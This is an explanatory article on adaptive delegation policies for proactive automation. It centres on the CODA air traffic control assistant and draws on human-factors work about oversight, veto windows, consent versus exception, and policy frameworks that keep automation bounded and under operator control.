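# Adaptive delegation policies: keeping proactive automation bounded, predictable and under the operator's control

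## What a delegation policy decides, and the air traffic control case

An adaptive delegation policy is a written set of rules by which an automated assistant offers to take, or takes, tasks from a person as conditions change. The subject is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Older work on the subject deals mostly with process plants, cockpits and remote-controlled vehicles. A detailed recent example comes from European air traffic control.

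An air traffic controller is responsible for one block of airspace, and several more aircraft are forecast to enter it in the next few minutes. Two coordination calls and a routine message for a pilot are waiting. Software on the controller's desk tracks all of this and could take over some of the work. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) use roughly this example in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* to illustrate CODA, an experimental software assistant for controllers whose delegation policy they published in June 2026.

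A delegation policy sets out in writing, beforehand, whether the software may handle a coordination call at all, whether it must ask the controller first, how long the controller has to object, and who takes over the call if the objection comes partway through. Without a policy, the programmer decides these points by default, and the controller may not learn what was decided until the busiest part of a shift.

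### Terms and aims

The operator, here the controller, is responsible for the work and can overrule the automation. Delegation hands a task to the automation, but the operator remains responsible for it. In CODA, when the assistant takes a task, a card on a screen moves to the assistant's side, and the controller gets a notice, a short reason and a way to take the task back. This does not authorize the assistant to issue the instructions that keep aircraft apart or to talk freely to pilots.

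Automation is proactive when it proposes or takes an action without being asked, in anticipation of demand. For example, it might offer to prepare a call a few minutes before a rush. An alarm that sounds after the controller has missed a call is not proactive in this sense.

Automation is adaptive when the system changes the share of tasks or the level of help, and adaptable when the operator does. Veyrié and colleagues call CODA a hybrid because the system can propose or begin a transfer, while the controller can refuse it, cancel it or switch the assistant back to manual operation.

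The question is how a policy can keep proactive delegation bounded, predictable and controllable. Automation is bounded if no rule or circumstance lets it take a task outside a stated set. It is predictable if the operator can tell in advance what it will do next and when its way of working will change. It is controllable if the operator can refuse, stop or take back a task in the time available. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

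An assistant can be bounded, predictable or controllable without having the other two properties. An assistant that may handle only transponder codes, the numbers by which radar identifies aircraft, is bounded. But if it changes codes at times that depend on a hidden forecast, and nobody can halt a change once it has begun, the controller can neither foresee its actions nor control them. An assistant that takes over all waiting work at six every evening and keeps it until seven is predictable, but it has no limits on what it takes and the controller cannot switch it off. A third assistant picks up any task it finds, including instructions that keep aircraft apart, at times nobody can guess, but it holds every action until the controller has had ample time to cancel. The controller stays in charge but has to spend the rush hour reading proposals and cancelling them.

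A controller needs enough time to refuse an automated action as much as the right to refuse it. If the cancel button disappears while the controller is still speaking to a pilot, the controller can't use that right.

### Why watching is not enough

All this matters more if people cannot reliably watch the automation and step in when it fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the classic argument that they cannot. The paper is mainly about process plants, and by an irony it means circumstances that produce the opposite of what one would expect. A designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator must then do whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and watch the rest.

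Bainbridge gives several reasons why an operator who has been monitoring automation may struggle to take over. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may perform almost like a novice. The takeover is also likely to come when something has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

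The operator also can't be counted on to notice the failure. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An operator who does stay alert has to judge the decisions of a computer that the plant installed because it decides better and faster than people do.

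Later writers call the combined effect the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which automation separates the operator from the process and the operator then performs worse when the process needs a human again. Much of what the operator loses is situation awareness, the grasp of what is going on and what is about to happen. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) made a similar complaint, observing that fifteen years of automation had created more and more jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do.

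How far this applies to a controller with an assistant is debatable. CODA leaves the controller actively in charge of keeping aircraft apart, so the half-hour limit on passive watching is probably not the main worry. Bainbridge also remarks that automation can make the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, which is more relevant here because CODA is meant to take over the easy parts. A coordination call may be routine, but making it is also one way a controller learns that an aircraft will arrive late or at an unusual level. A controller who did not make the call may have to work this out later, under pressure.

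Checking can also add to operators' workload. Bainbridge cites an experiment reported by Ephrath in 1980 in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Controllers who reviewed CODA similarly did not want to lose time to checking, and they recommended moderate use to preserve their skills.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) treat an irony as a solution that makes the problem worse. They apply the idea to training, procedures, design and automation, the main remedies of human factors engineering. A delegation policy is a procedure for using automation, so it is open to the same criticism. It leaves the controller worse off if the rules for sharing work take more attention than the work did.

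### Levels of automation

One old response to these difficulties is to allow levels of automation between none and full. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators and sensors, and treated human control as varying with the degree of automation. The scale that bears their names has ten steps, from the person doing everything to the computer acting alone. In between, the computer may offer options, recommend one, carry it out on approval, or carry it out unless the person stops it.

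*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains why such scales have intermediate levels. Designers had traditionally assigned each task to either the human or the machine, but researchers had recently begun to discuss intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved, improve situation awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension. They split the work into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and each stage can have its own level of automation. This framework describes CODA fairly well, since CODA automates a great deal of sensing and forecasting but very little action.

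A level of automation leaves open most of what the controller in the opening episode needs to know. "The system acts unless someone stops it" describes only the relation between person and machine at one moment. The policy has to specify the rest: which tasks the system may take, in what traffic, how long the person has to stop it, and what moves the system from one level to another. Two products at the same level could differ on all of these points, and only one of them might be safe to work beside.

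The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also uses levels. Its 2024 guidance, as Veyrié and colleagues summarise it, places human-AI cooperation and collaboration under human oversight at Level 2. The upper half, Level 2B, covers systems that can readjust strategies and the division of tasks in real time while person and machine keep a shared picture of the situation. CODA's designers aim for Level 2B, but they present the system as an early exploration rather than a mature example.

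### CODA

An en-route controller handles cruising aircraft within a sector, a defined portion of the airspace. Veyrié and colleagues divide the job into preventing collisions and keeping the flow of traffic orderly. Preventing collisions is critical, and the controller never delegates it. Keeping the flow orderly includes many smaller tasks, such as assigning a standard arrival route, passing on weather or pressure information and preparing to hand an aircraft to the next sector. CODA may help with some of this work, depending on the traffic and the task.

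CODA stands for COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant. The SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking, a European partnership for research on air traffic management, funds the project under the EU's Horizon Europe programme. SESAR 3 JU's *Operational services and environment description (OSED)* (2024) lists nine partners, coordinated by Deep Blue, a firm in Rome. The others are the French civil aviation school ENAC, the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, the Spanish research centre CRIDA, the Technical University of Madrid, the University of Granada, the company BrainSigns, the air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL and IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations. The document's first draft dates from October 2023 and its third submission from May 2024.

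The project's early texts gave the assistant a larger role than the final policy does. CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant*, the entry in the EU's public register of research projects, describes a controller whose workload is medium but will soon exceed what a person can handle. The system predicts this and "decides how to act". It may raise the level of automation, switch on further AI tools or request that the sector be split. SESAR 3 JU assumed that reliable digital assistants would one day carry out both routine and complex tasks, including making decisions, and one of its future scenarios covered conflict resolution. The 2026 policy rules out conflict resolution and limits the assistant to non-critical support, a narrower role that a designer has some hope of specifying completely.

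The system has four layers. The first uses logged events to gather the operational context: how many aircraft are in the sector or about to enter it, which tasks are pending, and what the controller has been doing at the workstation. It does not interpret radio conversation. The second layer uses physiological and behavioural signals to estimate the controller's workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. It combines these into a readiness index of low, medium or high, with a confidence level for the estimate. Despite the name, a high value means the controller needs more support. The third layer, the strategy engine, uses the present and predicted values of traffic, task load and readiness to select a mode, a named setting that fixes how much initiative the assistant has. The last layer is the interface, where the controller can see the current mode and who holds each task, and can step in.

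There are three modes. In Manual, the controller keeps every task while the assistant monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, the assistant recommends taking over certain non-critical tasks and waits for the controller's approval. In Proactive-Strong, the assistant starts transferring such tasks itself, notifies the controller at once and gives the controller a short time to cancel.

### How the team gathered the requirements

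Three workshops at ENAC in Toulouse shaped the rules and the interface. Thirteen people from outside the research team took part: eight expert en-route controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students specialising in data visualisation. All eight experts taught at ENAC and had more than fifteen years of experience.

| Session | Outside participants | Material and purpose |
|---|---|---|
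| 22 November 2023, 3 hours | 4 expert controllers, 3 student controllers | Current work, candidate tasks for support, first sketches |
| 24 July 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers, 2 engineering students | Review of mock-ups and first working screens |
| 2–3 October 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers | Review of the final prototype and conditions for accepting it |

To avoid steering people towards automation, the researchers began the first session by asking about routine activities and the burdens of coordination. They then asked which tasks should stay with the controller and when help would be unsafe or disruptive. Between sessions, the team turned the answers into mock-ups and then into a working research prototype. Four researchers facilitated the three workshops, took structured notes, grouped the comments into themes and translated each theme into a requirement.

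Repeated comments could change the design, but so could a single remark if it exposed a safety-critical ambiguity, for instance about who owned a task. This seems right for collecting requirements, because a controller who cannot tell whether the assistant has taken a call has found a real fault, whatever the other seven think. It also means the resulting list does not measure how widely controllers hold any particular view.

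Few experts took part, and fewer saw the more concrete versions of the design. The sessions had four, two and two experts, and since the total is eight, no expert attended twice. A concern that recurred in a later session therefore came from new people, which gives it some weight, but no controller who criticised an early version returned to assess the changes. Only two experts saw the final prototype, and they made the most specific demands about timing. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent European controllers and may be unusually open to advanced automation.

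The workshops produced a set of requirements and a prototype. This fits the target SESAR 3 JU had set, which was to move from technology readiness level 1 to level 2 on a nine-level scale, roughly from basic principles to a formulated concept. The researchers did not measure whether controllers understood the display faster, had less workload, kept better situation awareness or handled traffic more safely. A companion paper from 2025 reports preliminary simulation results, and the 2026 paper leaves performance to that work and to later trials.

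## Which tasks the automation may take, and in what circumstances

The simplest way to bound an assistant is to give it a list of tasks. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, took roughly this approach to delegation. They collected 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house, and paid American workers on an online job marketplace to say how much of a task they would hand to an AI. Each respondent read a description of one task, rated it on factors such as difficulty and risk, and chose one of four answers ranging from no AI help to full automation.

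In Lubars and Tan's survey of 100 tasks, the most common choice was for the person to lead and the AI to assist. When they averaged the 992 usable responses by task, none of the tasks came out in favour of full automation. But people who rated the same task hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.063 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Cleaning the house was among the most disputed tasks. People differ, but a label like that also leaves respondents to imagine the circumstances for themselves.

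In air traffic control, whether automation may take a task can depend on the circumstances. At the last CODA workshop, controllers sorted the project's tasks into critical, not critical and conditional. Whether holding, in which an aircraft circles until there is room for it, was critical depended on how many aircraft were involved. Veyrié and colleagues therefore judge a task's eligibility in its present context. On this view, an assistant is bounded if every task it takes is eligible when it takes it.

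### CODA's five conditions

CODA's designers began with a catalogue of routine events in en-route control, from first radar contact to detours around weather. The software uses these events to estimate how busy the controller is and to find tasks it might help with. An event can be in the catalogue without being something the controller may delegate. For that, all five of these conditions must hold:

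1. The task does not directly create, change or replace a clearance (a controller's authorisation to a pilot) that is safety-critical or keeps aircraft apart.
2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the minimum distances between aircraft.
3. Its duration and its consequences are limited.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
5. Nothing in the local traffic, coordination or communications makes it ambiguous to delegate.

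The assistant may never steer aircraft by giving headings, change levels or speeds to separate or queue aircraft, issue holding clearances, detect or resolve conflicts, or handle emergencies. It also may not take over any instruction whose timing or content bears directly on the minimum distances. The controllers had called holding conditional, but the designers left holding clearances with the controller.

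For the remaining tasks, Veyrié and colleagues give examples of what the assistant may do and when it must not intervene. They do not claim that these examples form a complete operating procedure.

| Task | What CODA may do | When the task stays with the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code change | Show that it is pending, remind the controller or prepare it for approval; in Proactive-Strong, take over managing it | The change is part of an abnormal or safety-critical situation |
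| Standard arrival route | Recommend the usual assignment and show the reason | The route is tied to resolving a conflict, the order of arrivals is unstable, or a local constraint is missing from the system |
| Standard information for pilots | Prepare a reminder and show which flight needs it | The information is safety-critical or ambiguous, or needs judgement about abnormal conditions |
| Preparing a coordination call or handover | Monitor pending items, remind the controller or prepare the task for confirmation | The sectors are still negotiating, the transfer conditions are unusual, or there is confusion on the radio |
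| Speed or route change to smooth the flow | Recommend the change | The change serves separation, conflict avoidance or an emergency, or the controller's local plan makes it inappropriate |

A high readiness index may help move the assistant into a more proactive mode, but it cannot make an excluded task eligible. Without that restriction, a tired controller in heavy traffic would get an assistant with wider powers just when the controller was least able to supervise it.

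### The same instruction for a different reason

When a controller wants an aircraft to fly a little slower, CODA may support the task if the change smooths the flow of traffic, but the task stays with the controller if the change stops the aircraft from catching up with the one ahead. Similarly, CODA may consider a conflict-free direct route that shortens a flight, but not one that solves or avoids a conflict.

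The pilot may hear the same words in either case, so a list of task names cannot distinguish the two. They differ in purpose, which radar does not record. For direct routes, the designers give a partial substitute that software can compute, namely whether the new route is free of conflicts. They give no comparable substitute for speed changes. Checking whether any other aircraft is close enough for the change to matter would sometimes give the wrong answer, because a controller may slow an aircraft with nothing near it to create a gap that will be needed ten minutes later.

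A conflict is a predicted loss of the required distance between aircraft. Some controllers' workstations already have tools that raise alerts about conflicts, but Veyrié and colleagues exclude conflict detection from the tasks the automation may take because they consider it inseparable in practice from monitoring separation, from the controller's tactical intentions and from the choice of remedy. A controller who finds a possible conflict is usually already thinking about which aircraft to move.

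CODA can still use an alert as information. An alert can block the delegation of an otherwise routine task, and the assistant may not take over any task for a flight in a detected or suspected conflict. An alert can also raise CODA's estimate of traffic complexity, which pushes the assistant towards taking more initiative elsewhere in the sector. That is reasonable because a controller busy with two converging aircraft could use help with the others, but the arrangement depends on the alert arriving before the assistant takes over a task for either of those two aircraft.

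### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

CODA's five conditions are written in ordinary English, but a programmer needs more precise rules. One of the older formal approaches is KAoS, a set of software services for governing automated agents. *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) separates what an agent is able to do from what it is allowed to do. Only actions in both groups are available to the agent. A KAoS policy can permit an action, forbid it, require it or waive a requirement.

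Each policy controls a class of actions. An administrator sets the context in which the policy applies by restricting the properties of those actions, such as the time, the destination of a message, the resources used or what happened earlier. For example, a policy might apply only to messages signed with an approved algorithm.

Much of CODA's boundary could be written as permissions, prohibitions and obligations. The assistant may prepare a code change for approval. It must not take any task for a flight in a suspected conflict, and it must notify the controller whenever it takes a task. The duty to notify is also part of the boundary, because the assistant may take only tasks that the controller can see.

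Policies can conflict. In an example from Jung and colleagues, one policy lets an agent communicate with everyone in a group, while a newer one forbids it to contact a particular member. KAoS detects the overlap and uses a numerical priority and the time of the last update to select which policy prevails. If that does not resolve the conflict, the administrator can remove a policy, change the priorities or narrow one policy until the two no longer overlap. Relying on the time of the update would be dangerous for an assistant like CODA, because a permission added this week could override a prohibition from last year. The prohibitions would therefore need the highest priority from the start.

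The two speed changes are harder to write down. KAoS has an extensible vocabulary, so a designer could add a property called "purpose", permit changes whose purpose is flow and forbid those whose purpose is separation. A person or a system would then have to record the purpose of every speed change. The notation helps by making this missing information easy to spot, but it doesn't supply it.

### Tiers of authority

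In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose a simpler form of delegation policy for AI agents, meaning software that plans and acts through other systems over many steps. They complain that developers bury decisions about an agent's powers in prompts and tool settings. Their Agentic Delegation Policy would put these decisions in a document that people can review. It covers the agent's purpose, authority, memory, coordination with others, assurance and later changes.

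The authority part has three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without human review. In the advisory tier, it may propose an action but must wait for a person to approve it. The prohibited tier contains actions it may never take, whatever instructions it receives.

The main example is a system that prepares patients to leave an acute hospital ward. One agent reconciles medication records, another deals with insurers and outpatient bookings, and a third drafts instructions for the patient, while a coordinating agent directs the work. The system may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and retrieve schedules on its own. If it finds a discrepancy, it flags the problem and drafts the discharge instructions for a clinician. It may never sign a discharge order, send the instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order. It must stop if missing chart data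 remain unresolved for two hours. A clinician resolves any conflict between the agents' outputs.

Arora and colleagues also want a team to justify using an agent before writing any such policy. The team must show, among other things, that the work is too open-ended for a fixed procedure and that the team can contain the risk. It must also set a target in advance, which for the hospital system is a reduction of at least 20% in discharge delays and medication reconciliation errors over 90 patient episodes. An automated code reviewer does not meet these requirements because its steps are mostly predictable and a simpler use of a language model would be enough.

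Irreversible or high-stakes actions are supposed to disqualify an agent, however well it does on the other criteria. Hospital discharge directly affects patient safety, but the hospital system still passes because a clinician must sign off before anything becomes final. The case for having the agent therefore depends heavily on the prohibited tier. If a later version could send instructions straight to patients, the team would have to make the case again.

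Staff could learn these tiers more quickly than a long set of logical rules. But like task lists, the tiers mostly classify actions by kind and can miss differences in circumstances. For example, drafting discharge instructions is advisory whether the patient takes one medicine or twelve. A version for CODA would have to assign a speed change to different tiers depending on its purpose. Proactive-Strong would also be hard to place, because the assistant begins a transfer and the controller can cancel it. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners about the design and identify testing on real systems as the next step.

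### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, mathematically define a delegation envelope, the set of actions an agent may take. Each action must fit what the person asked for, rest on admissible evidence, follow a permitted method and fall within the agent's authority. The agent must ask when an action is at the envelope's boundary, and must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing when the action is outside it.

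They illustrate this with an assistant that rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same, the fare rises by no more than 200 and its fare data is less than fifteen minutes old. Within these limits it may reserve a fare and draft a notice to the traveller, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. This resembles CODA's approach, since whether rebooking falls inside the set depends on its details.

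Software often cannot be sure that an action passes a test, especially if it has to interpret a request in ordinary language. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second definition using probabilities. An action *a* is inside the envelope if

P(all four tests hold, given what the system knows) ≥ α(R(a))

Here R(a) is the severity of the action and α is the confidence required. The required confidence never falls as severity rises. Reformatting a document might need little confidence, while a medical recommendation would need much more.

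Requiring all four tests to hold is stricter than it looks. Suppose each test has a 97% probability of holding and the tests are independent. The probability that all four hold is 0.97⁴, or about 88.5%. If the action requires 95%, the system must not take it, even though each test clears 95% on its own. To reach 95% for all four together, each test would need a probability of about 98.7%.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent, because a single out-of-date record could make several of them fail together. The joint probability would be 97% if the failures always coincided and 88% if they never overlapped, so independence is close to the worst case. A designer who doesn't know how the failures overlap can only rely on 88%, and adding more tests with the same error rate lowers that figure.

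CODA has a confidence estimate for the controller's mental state, but it does not put a probability on eligibility. Its five conditions are verbal, and they don't specify how sure the software must be that a speed change is unrelated to separation. The envelope, by contrast, requires the designer to choose a number. That number is meaningful only if the system is right 97% of the time when it reports 97% confidence, and Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework with no experiment that could test this.

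They also point out that several permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. A company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. An envelope therefore needs rules for sequences as well as for single actions. CODA's five conditions apply to one task at a time, and none limits how many tasks the assistant may hold. Taking over one coordination call may do no harm, but if the assistant took over every call for half an hour, the controller could end up knowing much less about the traffic.

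### Instructions held back on purpose

The hardest case for any of these schemes is a routine instruction that the controller is deliberately withholding. Veyrié and colleagues list several reasons for waiting. The controller may want to keep the order of the aircraft open, or may be waiting for a pilot to read back an earlier message. The next sector may not have agreed the terms of a transfer. The radio frequency may be crowded. Or the controller may expect two aircraft to get in each other's way although no formal conflict exists yet.

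A controller may delay assigning an aircraft its standard arrival route while waiting to see which of two aircraft should go first. If the route is the usual one, the flight is in no detected conflict and the task has been pending for several minutes, these data make it look as though the controller has been too busy to do it.

CODA's measure of workload could make this worse, because the number of pending tasks is one of the inputs to its estimate of task load. A controller who deliberately holds back four instructions will therefore look busier than one who has issued them, and the assistant will be closer to offering to take them over or starting to do so.

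A more sophisticated test on the same data cannot fix this. Two situations can be identical in everything the system records, even though the controller has forgotten the instruction in one and is holding it back in the other. Any fixed test must return the same result for both. Allowing delegation is wrong when the controller is holding the instruction back, but refusing it leaves the controller who forgot without help.

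Using probabilities does not solve this problem either. Suppose that the controller is deliberately waiting in one of every twenty situations that look like this, and that nothing else could make delegation unacceptable. A perfectly calibrated system would assign a 95% probability to delegation being acceptable in all twenty. That probability is correct on average, but it would meet a 95% requirement every time, including when the controller was waiting.

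So an eligibility test can cover only the intent represented in its data, and designers can extend it to more cases by representing more of that intent. Some reasons for waiting may be detectable. An unfinished negotiation with the next sector might appear in the coordination records, and software could measure how crowded a frequency is without understanding the conversation. A missing readback is harder for CODA to detect because it does not interpret radio speech. A preference about the order of two aircraft may not appear in the data until the controller acts on it.

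The controller could also tell the system that they are holding back an instruction. CODA allows this by letting the controller keep a particular flight in Manual. This solves the problem for that flight but requires an extra action, probably at a bad time. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that managing the assistant by hand can add to the workload. If controllers had to mark every instruction they were holding back, many would probably stop doing so or switch the assistant off.

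A more promising approach is to choose actions that do little harm when the system guesses wrong. If the assistant prepares the arrival route and leaves it on the screen, the controller only has to glance at an unwanted proposal. If it sends the route to the pilot, the controller may lose the option that the delay was meant to protect. The conditions on limited consequences and reversibility therefore give some protection even when the software has misjudged the purpose. They would give more if designers counted a lost option as a consequence, since a task that can be reversed on the screen may still have disrupted the controller's plan.

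Armesto and Kolb accept that some norms are tacit, disputed or quick to change, and they want a system to reveal where authority is missing instead of writing a rule that hides the gap. This is good advice when the system has some sign of a gap, such as a missing meeting time in a travel request. The pending arrival route has no such sign because every field is complete.

CODA leaves these cases to the controller, who can reject or defer the proposal, cancel the transfer or take the task back. In effect, the controller applies part of the fifth condition, the one about ambiguity, after the software has judged the task eligible. How well CODA is bounded therefore depends on how well the controller can intervene. If the controller has too little time to object, the assistant can take a task that the written policy leaves with the controller. Veyrié and colleagues conclude that their classification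 of tasks still needs to be turned into criteria that can be tested in operation, with explicit boundary conditions and rules for recovery.

### Stating a boundary and keeping to it

Even a complete boundary would only describe what the automation ought to do, so KAoS enforces its policies from outside the software they govern. Jung and colleagues stress that this software does not have to cooperate, which means a policy can restrain it even if it is badly designed, faulty or malicious.

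Arora and colleagues expect developers of agents built on language models to spread a delegation policy across prompts, tool definitions, policy engines and monitors. These differ greatly in how strongly they enforce the policy. For example, developers could implement a rule against a hospital agent messaging patients by giving it no tool for sending those messages, which makes sending them impossible. They could also give the agent the tool and a prompt telling it not to use it, but then the rule holds only if the model follows the prompt.

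Outside enforcement works only for rules that software can check, such as a ban on taking any task for a flight on the conflict list. The purpose of a speed change is the hardest part of CODA's boundary to specify. It is also the hardest to enforce, because software cannot block a speed change on the basis of its purpose without a reliable record of that purpose.

Outsiders often have little evidence about whether an agent complies with its policy. Arora and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, in which 25 had no published internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing. They add that developers may have run tests without publishing them. They propose that teams derive tests from the written policy, including attempts to make the agent cross from one tier into another, and repeat the tests after a model upgrade.

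Armesto and Kolb suggest scoring such tests with two rates. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the system carries out without referring them to a person. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases that it refers even though the policy let it act alone. An evaluator needs both, because a system that refers everything to a person gets a perfect false-autonomy score but saves no work.

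Measuring either rate also requires a judge who knows which actions the policy allowed. An experienced controller could tell from a recording whether a transponder code change during an emergency was allowed. But if a controller held back an arrival route on purpose, the recording may look the same as if they had forgotten it, and the evaluator would have to ask the controller who was on duty.

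## Informing, asking, or acting unless stopped

Once a task is eligible, the policy must also set how much initiative the assistant may take on it. Veyrié and colleagues give each of CODA's three modes an authority contract, which specifies who proposes a transfer, who decides on it and what happens if the controller does not respond.

| Mode and contract | Who proposes a transfer | Who decides | What silence means |
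|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: monitor and inform | Only the controller | The controller | Nothing changes |
| Proactive-Light: recommend and wait for approval | The assistant | The controller, by approving or rejecting | No: the task stays with the controller |
| Proactive-Strong: start, notify and allow a veto | The assistant | The assistant, unless the controller vetoes in time | Yes: the task goes to the assistant |

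The last column matters most in a rush, when the controller is busy talking to pilots and has little attention for the assistant. If the controller doesn't respond in Proactive-Light, a routine coordination call waits until the controller gets to it, which may be late. In Proactive-Strong, the assistant makes the call, even if the controller had a reason not to delegate it.

CODA's designers seem aware of this, because they want the display to answer questions such as "what will happen if I do nothing". The display previews whether the task will stay with the controller, wait for confirmation or move to the assistant after a grace period, with a countdown where one applies. A task that the assistant has only offered to take appears between the controller's column and the assistant's until the controller responds.

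The designers chose three modes as a compromise. More modes would allow finer adjustment, but controllers would find it harder to keep a consistent understanding of what the assistant does and might mistake one mode for another. With only manual and automatic modes, the designers could not distinguish between the assistant offering a transfer and starting one itself. They have not tested whether three is the right number.

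Some terms of the contract need to be more precise. Veyrié and colleagues describe Manual as leaving every task to the controller, yet their interface lets the controller assign a task directly to CODA in that mode. The two are compatible if Manual restricts only who may start a transfer, but the contract should specify this. It should also specify when an unanswered offer expires. A call that was safe to hand over at 10:02 may be under negotiation by 10:06, and a controller who accepts the offer then would be approving a handover proposed under earlier conditions.

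The interface also lets the controller apply one decision to several tasks that share a flight or a type. This saves effort, but someone who approves six code changes at once has probably not looked at each one.

### Consent and exception

Aviation researchers have older names for the two proactive contracts. Proactive-Light is a form of management by consent, in which the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees. Proactive-Strong adds a notice to management by exception, in which the automation can start on its own and the pilot intervenes if necessary.

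*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that pilots strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality shifted their preferences towards exception. CODA's designers intend Proactive-Strong for roughly these conditions, so the survey gives the design some support. The survey also found that automation had surprised 78.2% of the pilots at some point.

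Asking for consent can fail as a safeguard even when operators prefer it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. Each descent contained a different problem that should have made the pilot refuse or intervene. The pilots often failed to notice the problem, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead.

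Olson and Sarter call these problems "conflicts", but this section uses "mismatches" because "conflict" could suggest aircraft getting too close. Their earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), distinguishes goal mismatches from implementation mismatches. A goal mismatch lies in the clearance itself, which may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation mismatch, the automation does more than the pilot expected, or less, or does the task in an unwanted way.

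Pilots were especially bad at detecting implementation mismatches, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers an explanation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits no longer scan all the instruments. They check the indications that would confirm what they expect, so they are unlikely to see an extra action.

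Olson's example is a change of landing runway. In some flight management computers, entering a new runway also deletes all the altitude restrictions the pilot had programmed for the descent, since they may no longer apply. The runway changes as the pilot requested, but pilots often do not check the restrictions and do not notice they are gone.

Operators may miss an error even when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

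Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, reports that pilots detected fewer problems when they had high trust in air traffic control and when they had low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is odd, because a wary pilot should check more. It counts against the idea that a little suspicion of automation will make people good supervisors of it.

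The same thing could easily happen with CODA. Suppose a controller approves an offer to prepare a handover, and the assistant also marks a related coordination item as dealt with. The controller will check the handover but may not notice the other change. An offer therefore needs to list everything that approval triggers, including side effects the designer considers too routine to mention.

Olson and Sarter studied pilots, who judge clearances from outside, whereas a controller judges offers about their own traffic and may do better. Their study did not compare consent with exception, so its results do not favour Proactive-Strong. Both contracts depend on the operator understanding what the assistant is about to do, and exception also requires them to react before time runs out. Consent protects an operator who is looking elsewhere, because nothing happens until they agree, but it gives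 much less protection to one who misunderstands the proposal and agrees to it.

### Weighing a question against an action

If asking and acting can both go wrong, a designer needs a way to choose between them. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed principles for interfaces in which either the person or the software can take the initiative. He complained that automated assistants guessed badly at what users wanted, chose bad moments to act and gave too little weight to the benefits and drawbacks of acting.

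His rule uses the probability *p* that the user wants the action, given what the software has observed. The designer assigns a value to each outcome, and the software picks the option with the highest expected value. For acting, this is

*p* × (value of acting when the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (value of acting when the user does not)

The software works out the same sum for asking and for doing nothing. The following values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

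| Option | The user wants the action | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −30 |
| Ask first | +6 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is worth less than acting when the user wants the action, because the question takes time. But an unwanted question costs far less than an unwanted action. The expected values are

Acting: 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 30

Asking: 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 2

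Asking is better than doing nothing when 8*p* − 2 is above zero, or when *p* is above 0.25. Acting is better than asking when 40*p* − 30 exceeds 8*p* − 2, or when *p* is above 0.875. If *p* is 0.8, acting is worth 2 and asking is worth 4.4, so the software should ask even though it is probably right.

Suppose a veto cuts the loss from every wrong action from 30 to 10. The remaining 10 covers the interruption and the work of cancelling. Acting is then worth 20*p* − 10 and beats asking when *p* is above 0.67. If the operator fails to veto half of the wrong actions, the average loss from a wrong action is 20, so acting is worth 30*p* − 20 and beats asking only when *p* is above 0.82.

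More generally, if the operator catches a share *v* of the wrong actions, acting beats asking when

*p* > (28 − 20*v*) / (32 − 20*v*)

An assistant that is 75% sure should therefore act if every veto works and ask if half of them fail, even though its predictions are equally good in both cases. The amount of initiative the policy can safely permit depends on how reliably the operator catches unwanted actions, so designers need to measure this under the conditions in which the assistant will act, including the length of the veto window.

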